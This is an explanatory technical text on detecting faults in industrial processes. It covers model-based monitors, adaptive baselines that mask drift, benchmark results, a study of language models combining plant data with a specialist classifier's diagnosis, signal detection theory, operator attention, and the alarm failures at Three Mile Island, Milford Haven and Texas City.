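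Learned models can miss small disturbances even when the product has not changed. *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) found that the errors of both PCA and an autoencoder hardly responded to minor instabilities in data from an olefins plant. The errors responded strongly to shutdowns and start-ups, but an operator can notice a shutdown without a model.

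### Raised limits and replaced readings

In the tank example, a limit that 1 per cent of normal readings exceed gives about 14 false alarms a day if the model checks once a minute. Operators would soon ask for a higher limit. Raising it so that only 0.01 per cent of normal readings exceed it cuts false alarms to one a week, but the model then detects the leak after four and a half days instead of three. The higher limit is probably still the better choice here, but not for a fault that stops growing just below it, which the model could miss entirely.

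Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, measured a similar trade-off on real data from three wind farms. Their PCA monitor, whose limit was set using a separate period of normal operation, produced 4 false events on the test turbines, compared with 17 for a standard alternative. But it detected only 5 of 18 real anomalies and missed all five at one farm. An anomaly counted as detected only after the equivalent of 12 hours of unbroken alerts, which works like a very long on-delay. The score used to select the monitor also gave double weight to accuracy in normal operation, which favored monitors that raised few alerts.

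Replacing readings can hide a fault more completely. Most models need a value for every measurement, so software must fill in missing readings. Liu and colleagues used the median from normal operation. This is harmless when a sensor drops out for a minute, but if a data-cleaning rule rejects the tank's outflow of 94 as implausible and substitutes the usual 100, SPE falls from 0.72 to zero. An estimate calculated from the other sensors would have the same effect, because it is calculated to be consistent with them. The software should keep the original reading, mark the substitute, and raise a separate alarm if it keeps rejecting readings from the same instrument.

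### A baseline that follows the drift

Sensors age, catalysts lose activity and the weather changes, so a monitor with a fixed model of normal operation produces more and more false alarms. Many monitors therefore adapt to changing conditions. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), for example, describe a detector that recalibrates itself from its past predictions to keep the false-alarm rate stable. But a slowly growing fault also changes conditions, so an adaptive monitor can adjust to the fault instead of raising an alarm.

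The simplest adaptive monitor keeps a running baseline *b* for a measurement *x* and updates it at every reading:

*b*(*t*) = *b*(*t*−1) + *λ*(*x*(*t*) − *b*(*t*−1))

The constant *λ* sets how fast the baseline follows. The monitor sounds an alarm when the gap *g*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) − *b*(*t*−1) exceeds a limit. If the measurement drifts upwards by *r* a minute, each update closes a fraction *λ* of the gap and the drift adds *r*:

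*g*(*t*+1) = (1 − *λ*)*g*(*t*) + *r*

The gap stops growing when the two effects balance, at *g* = *r*/*λ*. If a temperature rises by 0.02 °C a minute, with one reading a minute and *λ* = 0.01, the gap settles at 2 °C, below the alarm limit of 3 °C.

| Time since drift began | Temperature above normal | Previous baseline above normal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1.2 °C | 0.3 °C | 0.9 °C |
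| 240 minutes | 4.8 °C | 3.0 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 500 minutes | 10.0 °C | 8.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 1,440 minutes (one day) | 28.8 °C | 26.8 °C | 2.0 °C |

If noise is ignored, the adaptive alarm never trips, even though the temperature rises 28.8 °C a day. A fixed limit 10 °C above normal trips after 500 minutes. The adaptive alarm misses every steady drift slower than 0.03 °C a minute, or 43 °C a day. Retraining a larger model every month on recent data can hide a drift in the same way, but in bigger steps.

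A slower baseline, with *λ* = 0.001, would trip the alarm after 163 minutes, well before the fixed limit. But if the temperature also swings harmlessly by 5 °C either side of its average between day and night, the slower baseline produces gaps of up to 4.9 °C and a false alarm every day. With *λ* = 0.01 the daily swing produces gaps of only 2 °C and no false alarms, but the fault doesn't trip the alarm either. No choice of *λ* removes this conflict.

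The simplest remedy is to keep the fixed limit running alongside the adaptive one. Engineers can also put a limit on the baseline. In this example, an alarm for a baseline more than 5 °C from its original value would sound after about 350 minutes. Before installation, they can check for the problem by adding artificial drifts to recorded data. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) includes such a test, in which one variable rises by 0.01 per sample for 300 samples. The monitor in the table would do very well on a test with only sudden jumps, so a test of an adaptive monitor should include drifts with several slopes and run much longer than the baseline's memory, which is about 1/*λ* readings.

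### Results on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark

The benchmark records 52 variables every three minutes and introduces each of its 20 standard faults eight hours into a test run. The table combines results from the two 2026 studies led by Ammar Khodja. The first four columns of figures give accuracy in per cent, and the last gives the AUC of the graph model, an autoencoder that also learns links between sensors. The first study's results leave out faults 3, 9 and 15.

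| Fault | Single limits | PCA | Autoencoder | Regression ensemble | Graph model (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: reactor cooling-water temperature | 87.1 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 99.7 | 0.515 |
| 5: condenser cooling-water temperature | 41.0 | 16.4 | 65.7 | 99.7 | 0.633 |
| 10: feed C temperature | 49.3 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 0.900 |
| 19: undisclosed | 42.3 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 69.4 | 0.802 |
| 3: feed D temperature, step | – | – | – | – | 0.500 |
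| 9: feed D temperature, random | – | – | – | – | 0.537 |
| 15: sticking condenser valve | – | – | – | – | 0.519 |

The regression ensemble predicts each variable from all the others and sounds an alarm when the combined error is too large. It beat single limits on 16 of the 17 faults that Ammar Khodja and colleagues reported, which supports the claim that a model can detect more than separate alarms can. However, PCA did worse than single limits on all 17 faults, and the autoencoder did worse on all but fault 5. Part of the reason may be that single limits raise more false alarms. If any one of 52 independent readings outside three standard deviations counts as an alarm, about 13 per cent of normal samples will raise one. Without false-alarm rates for each method, it is hard to tell how much the single limits' better results would help an operator.

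As with the leaking tank, the controller compensates for fault 4, and the fault shows in the cooling-water flow. Limits on individual readings detected it well, but the graph model did barely better than guessing. A likely reason is that Ammar Khodja and colleagues subtracted the average of each two-and-a-half-hour window from the readings. Once a valve has settled in a new position, this subtraction makes it look as if the valve had never moved.

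The graph model's average AUC over all 20 faults was 0.772. Leaving out faults 3, 9 and 15, which many researchers consider undetectable and routinely exclude, would raise it to 0.816. Excluding them makes published averages look too good to a reader who wants to know which faults a monitor will miss. Faults 3 and 9 are hard to detect because the 52 variables include the flow of feed D but not its temperature, so a thermometer on the pipe would probably help more than a better model.

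The hard faults may still be detectable. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports better detection than rival methods on several of them, including faults 9 and 15. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) simulated small versions of faults 3, 4 and 9, each in only one of ten parallel plants. PCA detected none of them. A method that fits a curved surface to the normal data did better on faults 3 and 4 at the larger of the amplitudes tested.

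Detectors do worse on data from real plants than on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark. In 2023 Hartung, Franks and colleagues compared deep-learning detectors on the benchmark and recommended reconstruction-based ones, such as autoencoders. Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *NoBOOM*, published the first collection of real chemical-process data for such tests, including data from a running process at BASF. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 detectors on that collection's data from two pilot-scale distillation processes. Average scores were far below those usual on the benchmark, and no method was best throughout. The Tennessee Eastman figures are therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting how many faults a model would catch in a refinery.

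### Diagnoses from a fixed list

After detecting a deviation, many systems name its cause. The best classifier in the comparison by Ammar Khodja and colleagues identified the benchmark's 20 faults with almost 99 per cent accuracy. But it could only choose among those 20. Such a classifier usually gives each listed fault a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

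The classifier's probabilities for the 20 faults on its list always add up to 1, so it must give a twenty-first fault one of those 20 names, possibly with a probability of 95 per cent. The operator has no sign that the real fault is not on the list.

The remedy is to let the software answer "unknown fault". Before naming a cause, it can check whether the readings resemble past examples of any listed fault, for instance by calculating a separate squared prediction error (SPE) for each, and answer "unknown" if all the errors are too large. Another technique, conformal prediction, returns every cause that the calibration data do not rule out at a chosen error rate. An empty list suggests a new fault, and a long list suggests that the readings cannot distinguish between the causes on it. An "unknown" answer lets operators know that they still need to look for the cause, though they will find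 it less helpful than a name, and a cautious setting will produce it often.

A ranked list of possible faults helps operators when it includes the real one. In Vyas and Mercangöz's 20 test scenarios, a rule-based diagnoser ranked a true fault first in 14 and among its top three in all 20. Most of the mistakes involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a blocked vent and a biased pressure sensor. An operator who saw only the top-ranked fault would have investigated the wrong one first in six scenarios.

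Explanations of an alarm can also mislead. Graph models learn links between sensors, which many researchers treat as clues to a fault's cause. Ammar Khodja and colleagues checked their graph model's links against 22 known physical connections in the simulated plant. None of the model's ten strongest links matched a known connection, while four of the ten strongest ordinary correlations did. Although the model could detect many faults, its links could still lead an engineer to the wrong equipment.

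### Language models reading plant data

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 Tennessee Eastman runs. Each model received a numerical summary of the 52 variables and had to label the run as normal operation or one of five faults, with no "unknown" option. In a further round, the models also received the diagnosis of a conventional statistical classifier trained on the same process.

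| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone (average) | 64.7% |
| Language models shown the specialist's diagnosis (average) | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |

The language models made the specialist's diagnosis worse on average. In 140 of the 295 cases where the specialist was right and the language model's first answer was wrong, the final answer was still wrong. The models also gave up a correct first answer in 15 of the 99 cases where the specialist was wrong. The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 correct diagnoses from the specialist but gave up 9 of its own 12 correct answers, while Claude Opus 5.5, which was as accurate as the specialist when working alone, accepted no corrections. Instructing the models to weigh both sources did not help.

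Kim's prompt described the specialist's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", which may have led the models to give it less weight. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting. For four of them, a higher setting raised unaided accuracy by 5.2 points but did not clearly close the gap with the specialist.

On fault-free runs, however, the language models were a useful filter. The specialist reported a fault in 14 of 25 such runs (56 per cent), but the false-alarm rate fell to 9.7 per cent after the language models combined its diagnosis with the readings. Their tendency to reject the specialist's diagnoses therefore removed most of the false alarms, but also many of the true ones.

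The content of the summary also matters. Kim's summaries reduced 24 hours of each variable to a few figures, such as its average and slope, so a short disturbance might appear only as a maximum. In separate tests on vibration data from bearings, Kim compared a generic summary with one that added the physical signs of particular kinds of damage. On one set of bearings, the richer summary cut the share of faults that the language models classified as normal from 48.3 to 0.6 per cent. But the share of healthy bearings classified as faulty rose from 26.1 to 87.5 per cent, and overall accuracy hardly changed. On another set, the richer summary also nearly eliminated missed faults and raised accuracy from 34.6 to 70.3 per cent, though the models classified almost every healthy bearing as faulty.

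Language models can also raise alarms themselves. In *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), an agent that monitored machine condition raised meaningful alarms 75 per cent of the time on a labelled data set. In 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, it produced one false alarm and one redundant one. At one check an hour, a false alarm in every 20 checks would come to more than one a day for each machine.

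Kim advises comparing the combined system with the specialist alone, and counting missed faults and false alarms separately. A plant that compared its language model only with the same model unaided would have seen a gain of almost 13 points but missed that the specialist did better alone.

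## The theory of missed signals: detection, false alarms and attention

Counting missed faults and false alarms separately, as Kim recommends, is the starting point of signal detection theory. The theory describes any observer, human or machine, that has to tell signals from noise. It explains why no alarm limit can catch every fault without raising false alarms.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

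A plant's running time can be divided into intervals that either contain a fault or don't. In each interval, the alarm either sounds or stays silent. An alarm during a fault is a hit, silence during a fault is a miss, and an alarm without a fault is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faults that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free intervals in which it sounds.

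The usual model reduces the evidence in each interval to one number, such as the difference between a tank's inflow and outflow. In fault-free intervals this number varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. During a fault it varies just as much around a higher value, *d*′ ("d-prime"). The alarm sounds whenever the number exceeds a threshold *k*. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, then:

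hit rate = Φ(*d*′ − *k*)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*k*)

With *d*′ = 4.65 and *k* = 2.33, the hit rate is 99 per cent and the false-alarm rate 1 per cent. Raising the threshold *k* to 3.09 cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent but lowers the hit rate to 94 per cent. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers have to increase *d*′, for instance with a more accurate flow meter.

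According to *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000), the main attraction of signal detection theory is that it measures accuracy separately from bias, the observer's readiness to report a signal. The same measures work for a person, a machine or the two together. But the standard theory assumes that every state of the world is either signal or noise, which fits a slow leak poorly. An analyst has to choose the day when the leak starts to count as a fault, and choosing a later day gives the alarm system a better hit rate. The fuzzy version avoids this choice by letting an event be a signal to some degree.

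### Why most alarms for rare faults are false

Suppose 0.1 per cent of intervals contain a fault. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are true, where *p* is the share of intervals with a fault, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate:

P(fault | alarm) = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

With a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, only 9 per cent of alarms indicate a real fault, because fault-free intervals are 999 times as common as faults. Filtering might reduce the hit rate to 95 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, almost exactly as the higher threshold above would.

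| In 100,000 intervals with 100 faults | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Faults announced | 99 | 95 |
| Faults not announced | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 9% | 49% |

Filtering makes an alarm five times as likely to be true, but it also makes faults without an alarm five times as common. Even so, only about one in 20,000 intervals without an alarm contains a fault, so an operator who checks during these intervals will almost always find nothing.

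### Adding the operator

An announced fault still needs someone to act on it, and someone may notice a fault that the system did not announce. Let *s* be the machine's hit rate, *c* the chance that the operator acts on an alarm, and *m* the chance that the operator notices an unannounced fault. Then:

detection = *s*·*c* + (1 − *s*)·*m*

The values in the next table are illustrative and based on two assumptions. The first is that operators who face mostly false alarms act on 70 per cent of the true ones, and that filtering raises that share to 95 per cent. The second is that operators who see fewer alarms look at the process less, so *m* falls.

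| | *s* | *c* | *m* | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults, unfiltered | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary faults, filtered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Weak signals, unfiltered | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Weak signals, filtered | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

The filter therefore improves detection of ordinary faults but reduces detection of weak signals. After filtering, detection equals 0.20 + 0.75*s*, so the filter leaves detection of weak signals unchanged when *s* is 0.64. A higher threshold alone would lower *s* from 0.90 to about 0.70, and detection would still rise slightly, to 0.72. Detection falls to 0.50 only if the filter suppresses small deviations especially strongly, for example through heavy smoothing or a rule that removes low-priority alarms.

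The operator's watchfulness matters as much. If *m* stayed at 0.50, detection would rise from 0.68 to 0.73 even with the filter that halves the announcements of weak signals. The result also depends on how often operators acted on alarms before filtering. If they already acted on 95 per cent of them, the filter can hardly improve their response, and detection falls for both kinds of fault.

With the table's values, the filter raises the total number of faults detected unless more than about two thirds of the faults produce weak signals. This total counts all faults equally, but a weak signal is valuable mainly because it leaves time to act. If an unnoticed leak sets off an ordinary alarm a week later, the plant has lost a week, but it has lost much more if the next sign is a ruptured tank.

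### The best setting for machine and operator together

The term *s*·*c* represents the machine and the operator as detectors in series, where the operator examines only what the machine passes on. In series, they can reject many false alarms but can't detect more faults than the machine does alone. The term (1 − *s*)·*m* adds the operator's own monitoring of the process, in parallel with the machine's. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, describe pilots and collision-warning software as working in parallel.

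Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed such pairs mathematically, with power-plant control rooms among their examples. They modelled the operator and the machine as watching noisy channels that are partly correlated. This correlation lowers *m*. If a faulty flow meter hides a leak from the software, it also hides the leak from an operator who reads the same meter. The faults that a machine misses are therefore likely to be harder than average for the operator to detect too, so an estimate of *m* based on faults in general would be too high.

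Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the machine and operator together. For the ordinary faults in the example, suppose that one missed fault is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Over 100,000 intervals, the unfiltered machine alone misses one fault and gives 999 false alarms, which is equivalent to 1,999 false alarms. The filtered machine misses five faults and gives 100 false alarms, equivalent to 5,100. The filter therefore looks worse to an engineer who considers only the machine. It is better when the operator is included, because about 30 faults then go undetected without the filter and 9 with it, and the totals become roughly 31,000 and 9,000.

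Sorkin and Woods concluded that a plant could gain a lot by considering the operator's workload when setting its alarms. A threshold that suits a quiet night may be much too low during a start-up, when the same operator has many other tasks.

### Compliance, reliance and crying wolf

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. In the formula, high compliance is a high *c*, and high reliance usually means a low *m*, since a person who trusts the silence has little reason to check the process. Meyer had suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment in which people made poor use of both valid and invalid warnings.

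An ideal user's compliance and reliance would be independent. Compliance would depend only on how many of the alarms are true, and reliance only on how many faults occur without an alarm.

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance in which people respond late or stop responding after many false alarms. *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) defines one version, probability matching, as responding to about the same share of alarms as one believes to be reliable. Strict matching would put *c* at 0.09 before filtering and 0.49 after it, so the example's values of 0.70 and 0.95 assume rather conscientious operators.

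Operators who can check an alarm against other information may instead check all of them. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that ignoring alarms harms safety while checking every alarm harms productivity. Stanton cites a 1984 observation of an intermediate response in process control. Operators tended to acknowledge an alarm that kept switching on and off before they had found its source, and a dangerous condition could develop in the meantime.

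Researchers disagree about whether false alarms also reduce reliance. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, had people fly a simulated drone with an imperfect monitoring aid. They concluded that false alarms affect compliance, that misses affect reliance, and that the two are "relatively independent". *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking study of a similar task by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, also supported the distinction. But its participants looked more at the gauges when the aid gave many false alarms. Under that distinction, only misses should have had this effect.

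Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) designed a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which showed a failure in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid signaled all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

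Misses did not affect compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds of students with no aid. They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-aid group in trials with no failure and no alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge even though their aid never missed a failure. False alarms therefore seem to have reduced reliance as well as compliance.

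Dixon and colleagues suggest that the students may also have tracked poorly because so many alerts distracted them. The test was also far from plant conditions. Half the trials contained a failure, the researchers told students which kind of error to expect, and a coloured flash after each trial showed whether the response was right. Control room operators recognise a false alarm within minutes but may not learn of a miss for months.

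The dispute matters for filtering because it concerns how removing false alarms affects *m*. If compliance and reliance are independent, removing false alarms raises *c* without changing *m*, and any extra misses should make operators more watchful once they learn of them. If false alarms also reduce reliance, removing them restores it, and operators look less. The fall in *m* from 0.50 to 0.20 assumes an effect like this.

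It is still unclear why false alarms do more damage than misses. False alarms may just be easier to notice. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation…*, tested another idea, that people side with an aid because it shares their own leaning towards false alarms or misses. They found no sign of this in a simulated baggage-screening task with aids prone to one error or the other.

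### Graded alarms

A likelihood alarm has more than two states, so it can show the operator how probable a fault is. In the earlier example, engineers could use both thresholds at once. Evidence above the higher threshold would trigger an "alarm", and evidence between the two would trigger a "warning". Of every 100,000 intervals, 195 would bring an alarm, and 49 per cent of those alarms would be true. Another 903 would bring a warning. Four of these warnings would be for real faults that filtering would have hidden, but the operator would have to find them among about 900 false ones.

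Warnings matter more for weak signals, since 40 per cent of the faults would appear as warnings. If operators act on a share *w* of the true warnings, and the other values stay as they were after filtering, detection is 0.495 + 0.4*w*. This exceeds the filter's detection rate when *w* is above 0.20, and the unfiltered system's rate when *w* is above 0.46.

Operators probably would not answer that many warnings. Ragsdale and colleagues had 60 students run a simplified process while watching another screen for alarms about two nuclear-plant faults. Half of the two-state alarms were true. In the three-state version, 90 per cent of the "Alarm" messages and 10 per cent of the "Warning" messages were true. The three-state version raised the students' ability to pick out true alarms for one fault from 0.47 to 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

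The experiment's design almost guaranteed that gain, because students chose whether to respond before they saw the indicators, and the two-state alarm gave no hint of which alarms were true. The diagnosis scores, which are more informative, rose from 0.92 to 0.97 for that fault and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the other, whose indicators were sometimes misleading. But students tended not to answer the warnings, which were true one time in ten, and so they looked at the indicators less often. This suggests that operators are unlikely to pursue warnings that are true one time in 226.

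Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people with graded alarms responded less often overall but were more likely to respond to true signals, especially under high workload. A plant could use graded alarms during busy periods and make someone responsible for reviewing the warnings on a quiet shift.

### Where the attention goes

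Signal detection theory describes how often operators notice unannounced faults but doesn't explain why *m* is low. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes the low value to how operators divide their attention. An operator usually has several competing tasks. When software handles one reliably, attention moves to the tasks that still need a person. The operator then knows less about what the software is doing, and misses its failure either by not looking at the measurements or by looking without taking them in. Much of this shift is not deliberate, so experts are prone to it too, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice and instructions do not prevent it.

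*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes how operators can come to check an automated aid less and less. Each correct diagnosis increases trust, and trust reduces checking. As long as the aid is right, checking less saves effort and has no bad consequences, so the operator checks even less the next time. A failure can reduce trust sharply, but the more reliable the aid, the less often this correction happens.

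Reichenbach and colleagues also found that, in their simulated life-support system, some participants accepted a wrong diagnosis even though they had opened every reading needed to reject it. Most of these participants could not say afterwards what the readings had shown. A log of which trends an operator opens can therefore overstate how much the operator has taken in.

Removing the competing tasks would not bring *m* to 1 either. Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) that people cannot, even in principle, be perfectly vigilant.

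### When rare checking is rational

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling such behaviour complacent. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that doing so blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". They argued that even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some faults, because checking takes time from other work.

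A simple model makes the point concrete. Suppose unannounced faults occur at a rate of *λ* per hour, a check costs *a*, and each hour in which a fault goes unnoticed costs *b*. An operator who checks every *T* hours finds a fault after *T*/2 hours on average, so the cost per hour is *a*/*T* + *λbT*/2. It is lowest when:

*T* = √(2*a* / *λb*)

If the intervals in the earlier example last an hour, the unfiltered system fails to announce one fault per 100,000 hours. If a check takes two minutes and an hour's delay in finding a fault is as bad as losing 100 hours of the operator's time, the best interval between checks is 8.2 hours, or about once a shift. An operator who follows this schedule will miss 88 per cent of unannounced faults that have to be found within an hour.

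Filtering makes unannounced faults five times as frequent, which shortens the best interval between checks to 3.7 hours. A rational operator would therefore check more than twice as often as before. On the attentional account, we should expect operators to check less often, because the filtered list has fewer alarms and a larger share of them are correct.

The best rate of checking depends heavily on the task and on the model used to calculate it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated this rate for a flight simulation and found that it was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability would not justify checking less in that task. The paper also applied the model to earlier data. People with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they improved with time, whereas growing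 complacency should have made them worse.

The theories differ mainly in what they predict for *m* when a filter removes false alarms and hides a few more faults. Under all of them, *c* can rise.

| Theory | Predicted effect on noticing unannounced faults (*m*) |
|---|---|
| Compliance and reliance are independent | Rises, once operators learn of the extra misses |
| False alarms reduce both | Falls, unless the extra misses outweigh the missing false alarms |
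| Attentional account | Falls, most of all under heavy workload, and recovers after a failure that operators notice |
| Rational sampling | Rises if operators know that silent faults are more frequent, and falls if checking becomes more costly |

An experimenter could separate the last two by telling one group of operators how often the filter hides a fault and letting another group learn this from experience. Plant operators are nearly always in the second group's position. With hourly intervals, the filtered system in the example hides a fault about once in 20,000 hours, or two years and three months. An operator who works a quarter of those hours would be on duty for one such fault in about nine years. Even a perfectly rational operator could not learn from experience how often to check, so someone else would have to work that out and tell the operator.

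## What accident investigations found

Hidden faults are too rare for one operator to learn from, but many occur across whole industries, and the worst lead to official investigations. Investigators can reconstruct what was in a vessel or pipe and compare it with what the screens showed. In the accidents described here, crews faced too many alarms, worked with a silenced alarm, trusted a false indication, or explained away a true alarm. Some crews had more than one of these problems.

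### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators. According to *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), the reactor could no longer shed its heat, its pressure rose until a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds later. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

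According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, the indicator light for this valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators concluded that the valve was shut.

Several readings contradicted the light. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe downstream of the valve, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling pressure in the reactor. But the drain pipe had already been running hot because of an earlier valve leak, so its temperature was a less useful warning than it should have been. The water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, was misleading. It rose because steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank. The operators took this to mean that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

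The crew also had far too many alarms. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and the Kemeny Commission criticised the lack of any system for suppressing the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor told the Commission that even before the accident, he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit.

Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running but missed two lights correctly showing that closed valves blocked the water's path. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. Nobody knows why he missed the other, according to the Kemeny passage quoted in Physics Today. The operators took eight minutes to find and open the valves.

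This is good evidence for filtering, since a shorter alarm list might have given the operators time to compare the pressure with the sump level. But filtering could not have corrected the valve light, because that required a sensor on the valve itself.

### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. While operators tried to restore normal running, liquid hydrocarbons flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The control system showed this valve as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator. The vessel overflowed into the flare system, where a pipe broke. Some five hours after the storm, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

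In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. This is two and a half times the rate at which, according to the Norwegian guidance, operators can be expected to give up on the alarm system. If they split the work evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and act on each alarm.

Comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it would have contradicted the valve indication. However, the control system did not calculate this balance, the operators did not know how to calculate it, and the screens showed the unit only in separate sections. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives these details in its comparison of the two refineries.

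The alarm flood came at the end of an upset that had already lasted hours, so it explains the crew's helplessness in the last minutes better than it explains the original mistake. Only a very well-designed filter would have helped. A filter that used the valve's indicated position to identify meaningless alarms would have made the same mistake as the operators, just as the pump rule fails when its status flag is wrong.

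### Texas City and Buncefield

On 23 March 2005, BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, was restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after a month of maintenance. After a garbled verbal instruction, the control board operator believed he should not send the heavy product to storage, so he closed the tower's outlet valve. The crew then pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

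The tower's level gauge covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. The CSB later calculated the true level.

| Time | Gauge reading | Height the reading implied | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night-shift filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The reading fell while the level rose because the gauge worked by buoyancy. Once liquid covered the gauge completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth, and the liquid became less dense as the furnace heated it. The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right to him.

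Two silent alarms also misled the operator. The tower's first high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the ten hours until the explosion. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at a slightly higher level but had failed. CSB investigators found that the operator took its silence to confirm that the level had dropped. Minutes before the explosion, when the pressure jumped, he noted that the high-level alarm on the drum below the vent stack had not sounded either, and the crew again blamed trapped gas. The drum alarm's float had corroded and had a hole in it.

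Comparing the flow readings would have exposed the problem, even though one of them was also wrong. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, when probably nothing was leaving. Even if both figures had been right, four fifths of the feed would have been staying in the unit. At that rate, about 300 cubic metres would have accumulated by 12:59 p.m., when liquid began to leave. But the two flows were on different screens, the control system did not calculate the balance, and the start-up procedure did not explain how to calculate it. The operator also thought that liquid was still filling the surrounding pipes and heat exchangers, because nobody had told him that the night shift had already filled them.

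The first alarm was correct, but operators had learned from experience to disregard it. They routinely overfilled the tower because too little liquid could damage the furnace. The level went beyond the gauge's range in 15 of the 19 start-ups from April 2000 onwards, including the last one, and the 14 earlier cases did not end in disaster. The high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours during those 19 start-ups. A working second alarm might not have changed much, because it would have sounded during the night while an operator was deliberately filling the tower past both alarm limits.

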